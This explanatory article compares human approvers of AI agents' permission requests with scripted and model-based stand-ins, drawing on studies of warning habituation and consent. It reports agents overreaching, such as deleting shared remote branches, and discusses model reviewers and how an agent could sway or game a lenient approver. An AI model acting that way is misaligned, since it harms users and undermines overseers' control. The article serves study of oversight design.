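# How human approvers of AI agent actions differ from scripted and model-simulated ones

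## What does an approver do, and what stands in for one when an agent is trained?

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools to edit files, run commands, send messages or spend money. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so many agent products ask for permission before taking a risky one. A permission request is a message in which an agent names an action and waits for someone to allow or deny it. The approver is whoever or whatever answers the request. A human approver is also called a gatekeeper.

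When training and testing an agent, developers usually replace the human approver with a fixed script, a second language model, or decisions drawn from a pool of human ones. These stand-ins save a great deal of labour, but if they answer differently from people, the agent can learn habits that work with the stand-ins but fail with people.

### One request from start to finish

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps a log of incidents in which its agents did more than users intended. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one in which a user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work on a software project, stored either on the user's own machine (local) or on a server that colleagues may share (remote). The agent listed the remote branches, picked out those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them.

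Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a Manual mode in which, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*, the program stops for approval before most file edits, shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and network access. The agent can read and search files without permission. It therefore works without interruption until it produces the deletion command. The program then shows the command on the screen and waits for approval before running it.

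How much the gatekeeper learns from that screen varies a good deal. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, catalogued the prompts of current products. Claude Code shows the raw text of a command by default, which suits programmers but is of little use to anyone else. Some ChatGPT prompts ask whether to allow an action but give no context. File edits often come with a before-and-after comparison. All the products let the user allow or deny an action, most add some form of "always allow", and the agent toolkit LangChain lets the user edit the action before it runs. Choosing "always allow" also approves later commands of the same kind, which then run without a request.

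If the gatekeeper allows the deletion, the branches disappear from the server, perhaps along with a colleague's unfinished work. If the gatekeeper denies it, the agent can try another route, such as deleting only local branches or asking which ones the user meant. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, a second model can review requests in the user's place. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, after a denial the agent receives the reasons and an instruction not to reach the same result through a workaround. Three denials in a row interrupt the agent's turn.

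The approver has to work out what the command will do and whether the user asked for it. The second is often harder. In another incident from Anthropic's log, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Cancelling a job is ordinary, but this one could have belonged to somebody else. An agent action that goes beyond what the user asked for is called overreach, and a good approver has to stop it even when the command looks routine.

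Runtime approval, in which an agent asks the user for permission when it is about to act, was close to standard in the spring of 2026. Wang and colleagues found it in 15 of 21 agent products as of April. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in late May and early June, and four of them asked the user to decide at least some of the time. The exception was ChatGPT's agent mode, which works in a remote browser and gave the user no chance to approve or deny anything. Runtime approval is less common in academic designs. Only three of the 21 proposed permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed have the user judge actions as they come up.

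These counts are already dated. Wang and colleagues wrote that no deployed product relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that a model would review actions by default on most of its subscription plans, and the current documentation extends this to interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan. Users can still switch to Manual mode, and repeated blocks return a session to manual approval, but the human approver is now the fallback in one of the most prominent coding agents. Michael and Roesner saw a less visible version of the same change in the Claude chatbot, which created an email draft without asking while the relevant setting read "Needs approval".

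### Why people cannot answer every request in training

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task, a program or a model scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the agent's parameters to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. One complete attempt is called a rollout, and its score is called the reward. In a common version, the agent makes several rollouts of the same task, and the algorithm reinforces those that score above the group's average. When the task involves a user, someone or something has to play that user in every rollout.

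The number of replies needed to train an agent can quickly become impractical for people to supply. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, trained agents to converse with simulated users. They reported that one run used about 2,000 tasks, with 15 passes through them, 8 rollouts per task and up to 16 turns per rollout, or at most 3.84 million replies. The run took about a day and a half, so the simulated user had to produce up to 30 replies a second. If a person needed ten seconds for each reply, matching that rate would take some 300 people working around the clock.

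Most turns in a conversation are not permission requests, so this overstates the load on an approver. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex at work inside OpenAI, in which 720 of 10,000 actions needed review. At that rate, the run would still require roughly 275,000 decisions, and developers train an agent more than once.

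Recorded answers from earlier sessions would help only partly, because the agent's behaviour changes as it learns and it starts making requests that nobody has answered. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) gives the same reason for simulating users, and traces the practice to early work on dialogue systems. *UserRL* used real people only in a small test, in which five doctoral students replaced the simulated user in two of its eight environments.

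### Scripted approvers, model approvers and sampled annotators

A scripted approver answers by fixed rules or by looking up a known correct answer. For the branch request, its rule might be to deny any deletion on a server unless the task file lists that branch. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) describes a scripted approver built into Proactivity-Gym, a simulated setting for agents that offer help unasked. A deterministic state machine, in effect a table of situations and responses, approves, declines or defers each request, and a language model then puts the decision into words. The reply may sound like a person, but the approver is still scripted because the table determines the decision.

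A model approver is a trained model that makes the decision itself. For the branch request, it might be instructed to decide from the user's messages and the command whether the user authorised the deletion. The reviewers in Claude Code and Codex work this way. OpenAI describes its own as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because only the party answering changes and the limits on the agent stay the same. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose and tool output from what its reviewer sees, so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. OpenAI's reviewer gets both, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. A developer can place a similar model in a training environment.

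A sampled annotator is a stand-in that gives the answer of one person, picked at random from a pool each time. Suppose ten people have judged the branch request and seven allowed it. Over many rollouts, the stand-in denies the request about three times in ten, whereas a majority vote would allow it every time. For a request that nobody has judged, the developer needs a model to estimate how the pool would have split, and the stand-in can be no more accurate than that estimate.

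### Three jobs for one answer

The same "deny" can play quite different parts in the making of an agent.

An approver may supply the label, which is the answer that training or evaluation treats as correct. Language models often do this job. The benchmark AmPermBench, for example, uses model-provided labels to stress-test one product's automatic reviewer, according to *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026). Human decisions serve as labels too. Anthropic collected 52 real cases of overreach from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone discovered the problem afterwards. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues ran their reviewer on requests that users had approved, and counted agreement in its favour. Both choices are reasonable, but both carry the approvers' mistakes into the labels. If someone approved a dangerous action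 and nobody noticed later, it would be missing from Anthropic's set and would count as harmless in OpenAI's comparison.

An approver may also be part of the environment in which the agent acts. Its answer then determines what happens next, such as whether the branches are deleted, while the reward can come from elsewhere, such as a check that the project still works. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments for agents, treats simulated users this way, as something an agent interacts with during reinforcement learning. Accuracy here means behaving like a person, and people make mistakes, so it differs from the correctness expected of a label. Whether a stand-in should copy those mistakes is a separate question.

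The approver may instead be used to test the finished agent, whose parameters no longer change. In one Proactivity-Gym scenario, an agent prepares a new flight booking overnight, gets the simulated user's approval in the morning and then books. Oh and colleagues tested 23 combinations of model and surrounding software in such scenarios. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) lists several older benchmarks that pair an agent with a simulated user, including τ-bench, which covers customer service. A stand-in that approves too readily would not damage the agent at this stage, but it could make a careless agent look competent.

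Developers can separate these jobs or combine them, and *UserRL* does both. In its environment for clarifying vague requests, one call to a language model writes the user's reply and another sets the reward for the agent's question. In its persuasion environment, the model playing the user writes a reply and reports how far its opinion has moved in a single call, and the reward is based on that report. If this simulated user gives way too easily, the agent gets its way and is rewarded for it. A training set-up in which each denial also reduces the agent's reward has the same weakness, because a lenient stand-in distorts both the agent's experience and its score.

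### Why the approval rate says so little

Three rates describe how an approver behaves. The approval rate is the share of all requests that it allows. The catch rate is the share of dangerous or unauthorised requests that it denies. The false-denial rate is the share of harmless, authorised requests that it denies. Papers on model approvers often call the catch rate "recall" or report its complement, the false-negative rate. They call the false-denial rate the false-positive rate.

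Take 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous, and two approvers who each deny 30.

| | Approver A | Approver B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests denied (of 10) | 9 | 1 |
| Harmless requests denied (of 990) | 21 | 29 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 10% |
| False-denial rate | 2.1% | 2.9% |

A lets one dangerous action through and B lets through nine. B also gets in the way of harmless work slightly more often, so B is worse on both counts, and the approval rate shows none of it. The reason is simple algebra. Write *p* for the dangerous share of requests, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false-denial rate:

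$$\text{approval rate} = 1 - \left[\,p\,c + (1-p)\,f\,\right]$$

With *p* at 1%, going from catching nothing to catching everything lowers the approval rate by only one percentage point, so the rate depends almost entirely on how the approver treats harmless requests. The catch rate is also insufficient on its own, since an approver that denies everything scores 100%. Both the catch rate and the false-denial rate are needed to distinguish a careful approver from one that rubber-stamps requests, approving them without examination.

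Trębacz and colleagues measure usability and safety separately when they report on Codex. For usability, they use the reviewer's approval rate on real requests, which was 99.1%. For safety, they use synthetic cases of overreach, of which the reviewer caught 90.3%. An approver that allowed everything would score 100% on the first measure and zero on the second. The two figures can't be combined to estimate how many dangerous actions got through in practice, because they come from different sets of requests and nobody knows how many of the real requests were dangerous. Figures for human approvers need the same care. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which is the approval rate of both approver A and approver B.

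## Why do people stop noticing repeated warnings?

Browsers and phones asked people to confirm their actions long before AI agents did, and most research on repeated prompts concerns these security warnings. The usual explanation for why people click past them is habituation, which means that people respond less to a stimulus as it is repeated. Experiments support this explanation fairly well. But people also ignore warnings for better reasons, and data from real browsers show that a warning's design and its record of false alarms matter a great deal too.

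### Habituation, tiredness, habit and choice

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains habituation as an automatic comparison that requires no decision or awareness. When people first see a warning, their brains form a model of it. When they see it again, their brains compare it with the model, and the response weakens if the two match. The model fades during a break, so the response partly recovers. A warning that looks different doesn't match the model, so it draws attention again.

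Tired people respond less to everything, including things they have never seen. Researchers can therefore distinguish tiredness from getting used to a warning by showing people something new. If the response returns, tiredness was not the cause.

Habit also differs from habituation. Vance and colleagues define a habit as a learned sequence of acts that a cue triggers automatically because the sequence has worked before. Someone who moves the pointer to "Allow" as soon as a box appears has a habit. Habituation requires no action and sets in earlier, when the person would normally start paying attention.

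People may also read a warning, understand it and go ahead because warnings like it have nearly always been wrong. Akhawe and Felt point out in *Alice in Warningland* (2013) that users may click past a browser warning because they didn't read or understand it, or because they made an informed decision to proceed. Both look the same in a log of clicks. Researchers haven't agreed on the main cause either. According to *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026), some studies attribute dismissed notifications to habituation and others to misunderstanding.

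Any of these can cause approval fatigue, a decline in scrutiny as requests accumulate, but they need different remedies. A night's rest should help with both tiredness and habituation. Changing how the warning looks should help a habituated gatekeeper but not a tired one. Neither should help much when the gatekeeper has correctly learned that the alarm is usually false. The obvious remedy in that case is to reduce the number of false alarms.

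### Five days in a scanner

Until 2018 the evidence for habituation to security warnings was thin. Vance and colleagues list eleven earlier studies, none of which followed people beyond a single session. Seven only inferred habituation from how people behaved or what they said afterwards. In one of these, by Krol and colleagues, 81% of participants ignored a download warning, and 56% of those said they did so because of their daily exposure to warnings. If habituation is unconscious, such explanations are weak evidence for it.

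Vance and colleagues ran two experiments to fill the gap. In the first, 15 people each lay in a brain scanner at the same time of day for five days while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Each day they saw 260 images for three seconds each, and 160 of these images showed security warnings. Half of the 160 came from 20 static warnings, each shown four times a day without changing. The other half came from 20 "polymorphic" warnings, which changed each time they appeared by gaining a symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. The remaining images showed ordinary software, and 20 of them were new each day to check for tiredness.

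Attention fell both within each session and over the week. The average number of fixations (points where the eye rests) per warning fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth, and time spent looking fell from 2.35 seconds to 2.08. Activity in the brain's visual areas also dropped with repetition. Both brain scans and eye tracking showed a slower decline for polymorphic warnings.

Attention recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline, and changing the warnings' appearance didn't increase the recovery. On the fifth day, the scans no longer showed significant recovery.

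Participants had to rate the severity of each image. They did so 99.8% of the time, and rated security warnings as more severe than ordinary software screens. So people can keep giving sensible answers while looking less closely at what they are judging. The decline was moderate, though, at about a fifth of the fixations, and the setting was unusual because participants couldn't dismiss a warning, had nothing at stake and had little else to look at.

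### Three weeks of app permissions

The second experiment measured decisions. Students used their own Android phones to visit what they believed was an independent app store. Each weekday for three weeks, they had to install and rank three apps out of ten. Before each installation, the store displayed the permissions the app requested. Four permissions were off limits: charging purchases to a credit card, deleting photos, recording from the microphone at any time, and selling browsing data. The students passed a quiz on these four and were told they could lose their course credit for reviewing too many dangerous apps.

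Vance and colleagues analyzed data from 102 people, who saw 7,248 permission warnings over 15 weekdays, or just under five a day each. Of these warnings, 2,695 included a risky permission. The researchers measured adherence, or catch rate, as the share of risky apps that people rejected. Overall, it fell from 87% to 64%. It fell to 55% for the 55 people who saw static warnings and to 76% for the 47 who saw polymorphic ones.

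Their statistical model gives an idea of the pace. Leaving aside the effect of overnight breaks, the estimate for static warnings is

$$\ln\frac{c}{1-c} = 2.082 - 0.027\,n$$

where *c* is the catch rate and *n* is the number of warnings the person has already seen. This gives 89% at the start. After 71 warnings, which is what an average participant saw in 15 days, it gives 54%. For polymorphic warnings, the decline per warning was less than half as steep.

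A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds of rejecting a risky app, a gain about as large as the loss from 29 warnings. This estimate is the least certain of the set because it is significant at the usual 5% level only on a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in one direction. As in the scanner, recovery was no greater for polymorphic warnings.

Habituation may explain only part of the decline. Nothing bad happened to anyone who installed a risky app, so some participants may have reasonably concluded that the warnings were empty. Others may have lost interest in the task. But neither group faced consequences, and participants were randomly assigned to their warnings, so these explanations can't easily account for the 21-point gap between the groups at the end. The polymorphic warnings weren't simply scarier either, since both groups started at 87%. Forgetting is also unlikely,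 because at the end participants rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6.03 out of 7, compared with 1.97 for the safe ones. The 11-point fall in the polymorphic group is harder to interpret and could have any of these causes.

Somebody supervising an agent could see 71 prompts in one sitting, without a night's sleep in between. At the rate of requests in OpenAI's snapshot of Codex, an agent generates that many in roughly 1,000 actions.

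Long-term studies are still scarce. Chiantera, Arciulo and Di Nocera (2026), in *Cybersecurity Warnings as Safety-Relevant Learning Mechanisms*, reviewed 17 studies and found that none tested whether a warning's effects lasted. Their search required terms such as "learning" or "training", so it could easily have missed work like the app-store experiment. When a replication changes the original method, a different result can also be hard to interpret. *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026) describes one that added a monetary incentive to a habituation experiment and changed the statistical test.

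### Habituation to one prompt spreads to others

Most of the boxes people click away have nothing to do with security. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) tested whether habituation to routine notifications carries over to a security warning people haven't seen before.

In one experiment, 600 online participants sorted pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, a notification showed their score, and they had to click "continue". At some point a security warning, or in one condition a picture of a yellow duck, appeared instead of the notification, and the task ended. This happened after the first picture for half of the participants, who had seen no notifications, and after the fifteenth for the rest, who had dismissed 14. Two of the four security warnings, which asked for the user's location or for permission to install a browser add-on,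 resembled the notification. The other two, which concerned saving a program and opening a spreadsheet with macros (small embedded programs), looked quite different.

According to the fitted model, people accepted the requests that looked like the notifications more often after seeing 14 notifications. Acceptance rose from about 25% to 46% for the location request and from 25% to 39% for the add-on request, though the second increase is significant only on a one-tailed test. Acceptance of the two dissimilar warnings didn't reliably change.

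The duck was there to test for tiredness. After 14 notifications, people took about as long to respond to it as after none, but they answered the location request more than a second faster. General tiredness should have affected both. However, responses to the save-program warning also sped up (p = 0.021), although Vance and colleagues count this as no change. They also concede that participants may have learned where to click or become absorbed in the task. Because the notification imitated Firefox's location request, a habit of clicking in a certain place could have carried over along with the inattention.

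Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2025) followed up with two field experiments and a brain-imaging study, in a paper also called *The Fog of Warnings*. They again found that habituation spreads between similar prompts, and that it spreads less when warnings look different or people have to respond to them differently. They argue that this spread can happen even when people consciously tell a warning from a notification.

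Software designers generally want every dialog box in a product to look alike. But if an agent's requests to edit a text file and to delete a colleague's branches look the same, approving a series of edits could make the approver less attentive to the deletion.

### Twenty-five million browser warnings

Repetition is not the whole explanation, because people still heed many of the familiar warnings in their browsers. Akhawe and Felt analysed 25.4 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome users saw during ordinary browsing in the spring and early summer of 2013. Some warned of malware (malicious software) and some of phishing, in which a site tricks people into giving away passwords or other information. SSL warnings appeared when the browser could not verify a website's identity. The clickthrough rate is the share of warnings that people bypassed.

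| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

False alarms probably explain a good part of this. Malware and phishing warnings came from a list of known bad sites with very few errors, so almost every warning was correct. Clickthrough on these warnings is therefore close to a measure of missed dangers, and Firefox's malware warning had a catch rate of about 93%. SSL warnings, however, often resulted from badly configured websites. Akhawe and Felt cite earlier work in which misconfiguration caused false warnings on 20% of the thousand most popular SSL sites. People who see many false warnings have some justification for ignoring them. The data also don't show which SSL warnings signalled a real attack, so the 70.2% clickthrough rate, like any approval rate, doesn't measure how many dangers people missed.

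But Firefox users also saw SSL warnings, and they bypassed them less than half as often as Chrome users did. Akhawe and Felt considered several reasons for the gap. Firefox's warning was more forbidding and included a picture of a policeman. Chrome also blocked access to some important sites outright when it found an SSL error. Users might have been cautious on those sites, so the loss of those cases could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

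Firefox also remembered exceptions. Suppose someone uses both browsers the same way, turning back from one suspicious site but visiting another nine times. Chrome shows a warning on every visit and records nine clickthroughs out of ten, or 90%. Firefox stores the exception after the first visit and records one out of two, or 50%. The "always allow" button in agent products would distort approval rates in the same way, which is one more reason not to compare them across products.

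Some of the Chrome data do look like habituation. The most common SSL error, a certificate from an unknown issuer, made up 56% of the warnings, and people bypassed it 81.8% of the time. Expired certificates made up 17.6%, and people bypassed those warnings 57.4% of the time. People also dismissed the common error faster: about half of the clickthroughs came within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt read the timing as a sign of warning fatigue. They also suggest that an expired certificate may surprise people because the site used to work, in which case the difference between the two errors would have more to do with expectations than with frequency.

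Extra clicks made little difference to whether people bypassed browser warnings. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet more people bypassed Chrome's. Getting past Firefox's SSL warning took three clicks, and 84% of the users who made the first two also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suspect that people decide once and then follow through.

Expertise didn't reliably help either. Linux users, who tend to be more technical, bypassed 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. The pattern reversed for Chrome's malware warning, and Akhawe and Felt did not test whether Linux users were more skilled. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that the people who supervise coding agents, who are largely programmers, will be more careful than everybody else.

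### Why laboratories made people look careless

The browser figures surprised security researchers because laboratory studies had found that people ignored warnings much more often. Akhawe and Felt compare their 33.0% for Firefox's SSL warning with two earlier experiments on slightly older versions, in which Sunshine and colleagues recorded 55% to 60% and Sotirakopoulos and colleagues recorded 80%. The warning's wording had changed in the meantime, which may explain some of the difference.

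The study setting may also explain why participants ignored warnings. In an exit survey, 46% of Sotirakopoulos's subjects said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. An experiment by Schechter and colleagues supports this explanation. Participants logged in to a bank's website, some with their own passwords and others playing a role with fake ones. Overall, 53% clicked through the warning, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did.

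Laboratories can also make people more careful than usual. In a 2006 experiment by Dhamija and colleagues, 15 of 22 participants clicked through a warning without reading it, and the researchers considered this a lower bound because participants knew they should be looking for signs of danger. Because the laboratory can bias behavior in either direction, there is no standard correction for it. The habituation experiments also have this problem to some degree. The app-store study took place on participants' own phones, but they were students who had to install three apps a day, so they had a reason to click through even if they didn't want the app.

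The same caution applies to a stand-in approver built from recorded human decisions. If the people who made those decisions had nothing to lose, the stand-in may be more lenient than a person whose own files are at risk.

### What changed when Chrome redesigned its warning

Google then tried to improve Chrome's SSL warning, which had performed worst. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015), in *Improving SSL Warnings*, simplified its wording and changed its layout so that the safe choice stood out. They made the button that led back to safety bright blue and moved the link for going ahead behind a plain "Advanced" link.

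In a test on pre-release versions of Chrome, users saw different versions of the SSL warning, with more than 4,000 warnings in each condition. Adherence, here the share of all SSL warnings at which people turned back, was 30.9% with the old warning. It was 32.1% with new text in the old layout and 58.3% with new text in the new layout, so nearly all of the improvement came from the layout. After the new warning's general release, adherence rose from 37% to 62%.

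Although these people used the same browser and faced the same kind of threat, a blue button and a hidden link nearly doubled the share who turned back. So inattention isn't a fixed human trait that a developer can measure once and copy into a stand-in. A rate measured with one prompt may be badly wrong for another, and may no longer hold for the original prompt after someone redesigns it or reduces its false alarms.

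The redesign did much less to improve understanding. In an accompanying survey, people chose between two descriptions of the threat. With the old text, 37.7% chose correctly, and with the new text 49.2% did, which is no better than guessing. Felt and colleagues also couldn't separate real attacks from false alarms, so their data can't show whether people became any better at telling dangerous cases from harmless ones. A layout that steers everybody towards the safe option will tend to raise both the catch rate and the false-denial rate.

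Adherence was still 61% several months after the release, which suggests that the effect was not just due to novelty. Felt and colleagues add that most Chrome users saw at most one SSL warning a month, so repetition had little chance to weaken the effect. Participants in the app-store experiment saw about five warnings a day, and their vigilance fell within three weeks even when the warnings kept changing. A well-designed permission prompt that appears many times a day could become less effective in the same way. It is not yet known whether users keep paying attention to warnings inside AI chat products once the novelty wears off. *Safety Nudges* (2026), which tested such warnings on people who already used ChatGPT or Claude, calls for longer trials to find out.

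## What do answers to permission and consent requests reflect?

Unlike browser warnings, which mean that something is probably wrong, phone permission requests and cookie banners are questions about what people want, so there is often no correct answer to compare theirs with. People may click "allow" because they understood the request and agreed, because they don't care, because they are in a hurry, or because the interface made it the easiest thing to do, so a click doesn't necessarily show a preference. Studies of Android phones and cookie banners have partly separated these explanations.

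### Approving without reading

Older versions of Android asked for permission only at installation. The user saw a list of everything the app could do, such as reading text messages, and had to accept the whole list or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) studied whether users read the list. The researchers surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others, who didn't know the study was about security, install a coupon app on their own phones.

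In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The researchers observed nearly the same rate in person, with four of the 24 people whose attention they could classify looking at the permissions list. Another ten knew about the list but didn't look, and ten had never noticed it. Three of those who knew about it said they used to look but had stopped. One participant had gradually stopped worrying about location access because so many apps asked for it.

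Many people would have struggled to understand the list anyway. Survey respondents answered three multiple-choice questions about what permissions allowed, and only 8 of 302 got all three right. The scoring was strict, and about half of the individual answers included at least one correct option. But in the interviews, only 9 of 25 people could say whether an app they had recently used was able to send text messages, which is no better than guessing. Layout caused some of the confusion. The permission to place phone calls appeared under the large heading "Services that cost you money", and 32% of respondents thought it let the app charge their credit card, almost as many as the 35% who knew it let the app place calls.

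Refusals could be uninformed too. In the survey, 57% of respondents claimed to have rejected an app because of its permissions, but only 5 of the 25 interviewees could describe doing so. Two of those five explained permissions very poorly, and one of the two got every explanation wrong.

### What people would have refused

Accepting a list of permissions at installation also reveals little about how people feel when an app later uses one. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) gave 36 people modified Android phones to use for a week. The phones logged 27 million requests for protected resources, roughly 100,000 per person per day. For three quarters of these requests, the user had no visible sign that the app was running. The phones also took occasional screenshots when an app requested something sensitive.

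At the end of the week, participants looked at these screenshots, learned what each app had requested, and said whether they would have blocked the request. They would have blocked 35% of 423 requests, and 30 of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one. Android had allowed all of these requests because the apps already had permission.

The answers depended on context. People would have blocked 29% of requests from apps they could see and 43% from apps running out of sight. In just over half of the refusals, they thought the request was unrelated to the app's purpose. One participant said, "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am." In about a third, they considered the data too private. Questionnaires about general attitudes to privacy didn't predict who would block more, although 36 participants are too few to rule out a modest relationship.

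People were judging what they believed an app needed, and a developer can influence that belief. Wijesekera and colleagues cite an iPhone experiment by Tan and colleagues in which people granted more requests when the prompt included the developer's explanation. An AI agent that explains its permission requests could also get more of them approved, even if its explanations are inaccurate.

### How well one answer predicts the next

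Android later began asking users the first time an app requested a certain kind of data, then reusing their answer. The "always allow" button in agent products works similarly. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) tested how often this policy would match people's wishes in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*. For an average of 32 days, 131 people used phones that asked them about once a day whether they would have allowed a request that had just occurred. They gave 4,224 answers, 60% of them denials.

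For the median participant, approving everything at installation matched only 25% of these answers, while reusing the first answer for each combination of app and permission matched about 85%. But the participants fell into two groups. The 53% whom the researchers called "Defaulters" gave the same answer at least 90% of the time, and their first answers predicted later ones 93% of the time. The other 47%, the "Contextuals", varied their answers with the circumstances, including whether the app was visible, and their first answers predicted later ones only 64% of the time.

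The researchers then trained a model to predict a new user's choices from other people's answers and the new user's own. It also used the type of permission, the time of day, whether the app was visible and which app was on the screen. After 12 answers from the new user, its median accuracy was 96.8%. With no answers from the new user, its median accuracy was 66.6% overall and 56% for Contextuals, which is close to chance. A stand-in built from other people's approvals could be just as inaccurate for someone whose answers depend on context.

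The 60% denial rate probably overstates what people would do in practice. Participants knew that a denial would have no effect, so they never had to give up a feature to protect their data. Wijesekera and colleagues expect that many people who denied everything would become more selective if apps stopped working. The rise from 35% in the earlier study also doesn't show that people had become stricter, because the second study's prompts were weighted towards the most frequent requests. More than half of them concerned nearby Wi-Fi networks, which can reveal a phone's location.

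### Cookie banners and the pull of the interface

Websites in the European Union must get consent before they store non-essential cookies, small files that can track a visitor. Researchers can change a consent banner's design without changing the underlying question, which makes the interface's influence easier to measure. In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Utz, Degeling and colleagues did this on a German shopping website with 82,890 visitors.

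Whether people answered a notice depended largely on its position. When it was in the bottom-left corner, 37.1% of visitors responded, but only 2.9% responded when it was a bar across the top.

Defaults had a much larger effect on the answer itself. One notice offered a checkbox for each category of cookies. Among visitors who either accepted or declined everything, 0.16% accepted when the boxes started empty and 83.55% when they started ticked. These figures exclude people who ignored the notice, so they overstate the effect across all visitors. Among all visitors, about 30% on mobile devices and 10% on desktop computers accepted everything when the boxes started ticked, compared with fewer than 0.1% when they started empty. Visitors saw the notices in rotation, so a difference in their preferences can't explain the gap.

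Data from Cookiebot, a company that supplies consent notices to websites, show a similar pattern across 2,000 sites. Acceptance was 5.6% when the boxes were empty by default and 98.8% when they were pre-ticked. Each site chose its own design, so other differences between the sites may have contributed.

Utz and colleagues also surveyed visitors about why they had responded, letting them give several reasons. Of the 61 participants who had clicked, 44 said the notice annoyed them, 16 thought the site wouldn't work otherwise, 13 clicked out of habit and 11 wanted to protect their privacy. Very few visitors took the survey, so these proportions may not apply to the rest, but people clearly made the same click for different reasons.

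*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) tested how the number of clicks needed to refuse affects consent. A browser extension showed consent pop-ups to 40 people in the United States on the websites they visited. Each person answered up to 32 pop-ups in eight designs. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points, even though people could still refuse on a later page. Listing the purposes of data collection, the companies involved or both on the first page lowered acceptance by 8 to 20 points.

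Afterwards, participants saw a summary of their answers. For 25 of them, the answers fell short of their ideal, although 11 of these still "somewhat" agreed with what they had chosen. They most often blamed the interface. This was a small, young and well-educated group, but a later field experiment had similar results. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) randomised the banners that people saw and found that placing options behind extra clicks strongly shifted choices towards whatever was easier to reach. People also accepted all cookies more than half of the time when no options were hidden in this way, so a good deal of acceptance doesn't depend on a hidden button.

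Extra clicks did little to stop people from bypassing browser warnings in 2013, perhaps because they wanted the outcome more than people answering cookie requests do. Someone facing a browser warning is trying to reach a particular site, whereas few people visit a site to adjust its cookies. People with a firm view about cookies also put up with some effort. In the German experiment, refusing took five or six more clicks when the boxes were already ticked, yet rejection was almost as common as with a simple "Decline" button.

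### How well has anyone measured consent fatigue?

Consent fatigue is approval fatigue caused by consent requests such as cookie banners. To measure it, researchers would need to vary how many requests people receive, keep the design of the requests constant, and check whether people's answers become hastier or less consistent with what they want. Most of the evidence comes from studies that did not use this method.

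Some of the evidence on consent requests measures annoyance. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites a 2024 Bitkom Research survey of about 1,000 internet users, 76% of whom said cookie banners annoyed them, but annoyed people may still choose carefully. Other evidence measures inattention. In an older study posted online as *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025), participants said they hadn't read 40% of the requests at all and had fully read only 11.8%. They also misremembered 15.3% of their decisions. However, they may never have read such requests, even when banners were new. Participants averaged 4.4 out of 7 on the study's "privacy fatigue" questionnaire, but this measures how weary people say they are and can't show that repeated requests changed their decisions.

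Only 17 of the 1,280 answers that Nouwens and colleagues recorded selected particular purposes or companies, and the researchers say it is unclear whether people were tired, uninterested or unable to make such choices. People who haven't already seen many cookie banners are also hard to find. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) cites a warning that participants in banner experiments may already be used to clicking "accept".

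In *Cookie Consent Dark Patterns and Website Competition*, Fradkin (2024) registered a plan for a more direct test, which would randomise both how often people see banners and what the banners look like. The best current evidence that repetition makes people decide less carefully is the three-week app-store experiment by Vance and colleagues, which concerned risky app permissions.

European lawmakers have nevertheless been trying to reduce the number of banners. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would make websites wait six months after a refusal before asking again, according to the law firm Freshfields. Another firm, Taylor Wessing, says the package would also require websites to accept automated signals giving or refusing consent, so that people could set their choices in the browser. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that the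 Council of the EU removed this requirement from its version in June 2026, before the European Parliament had taken a position.

The privacy group noyb called the deleted provision the only one that would have made things simpler. The media company Bertelsmann opposed the proposals, arguing in its *Digital Omnibus* that they would not reduce consent fatigue. Without a good measure of fatigue, neither side can easily show how much either version would reduce it.

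A stronger argument for browser settings is that they save time. Farronato and colleagues estimate that letting people decide once in the browser would benefit them much more than improving the banners, because they would no longer have to decide on every site. The Android results suggest, though, that a single standing answer would often be wrong for people who decide by context, even if it suits those who always decide the same way.

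### Reading a log of approvals

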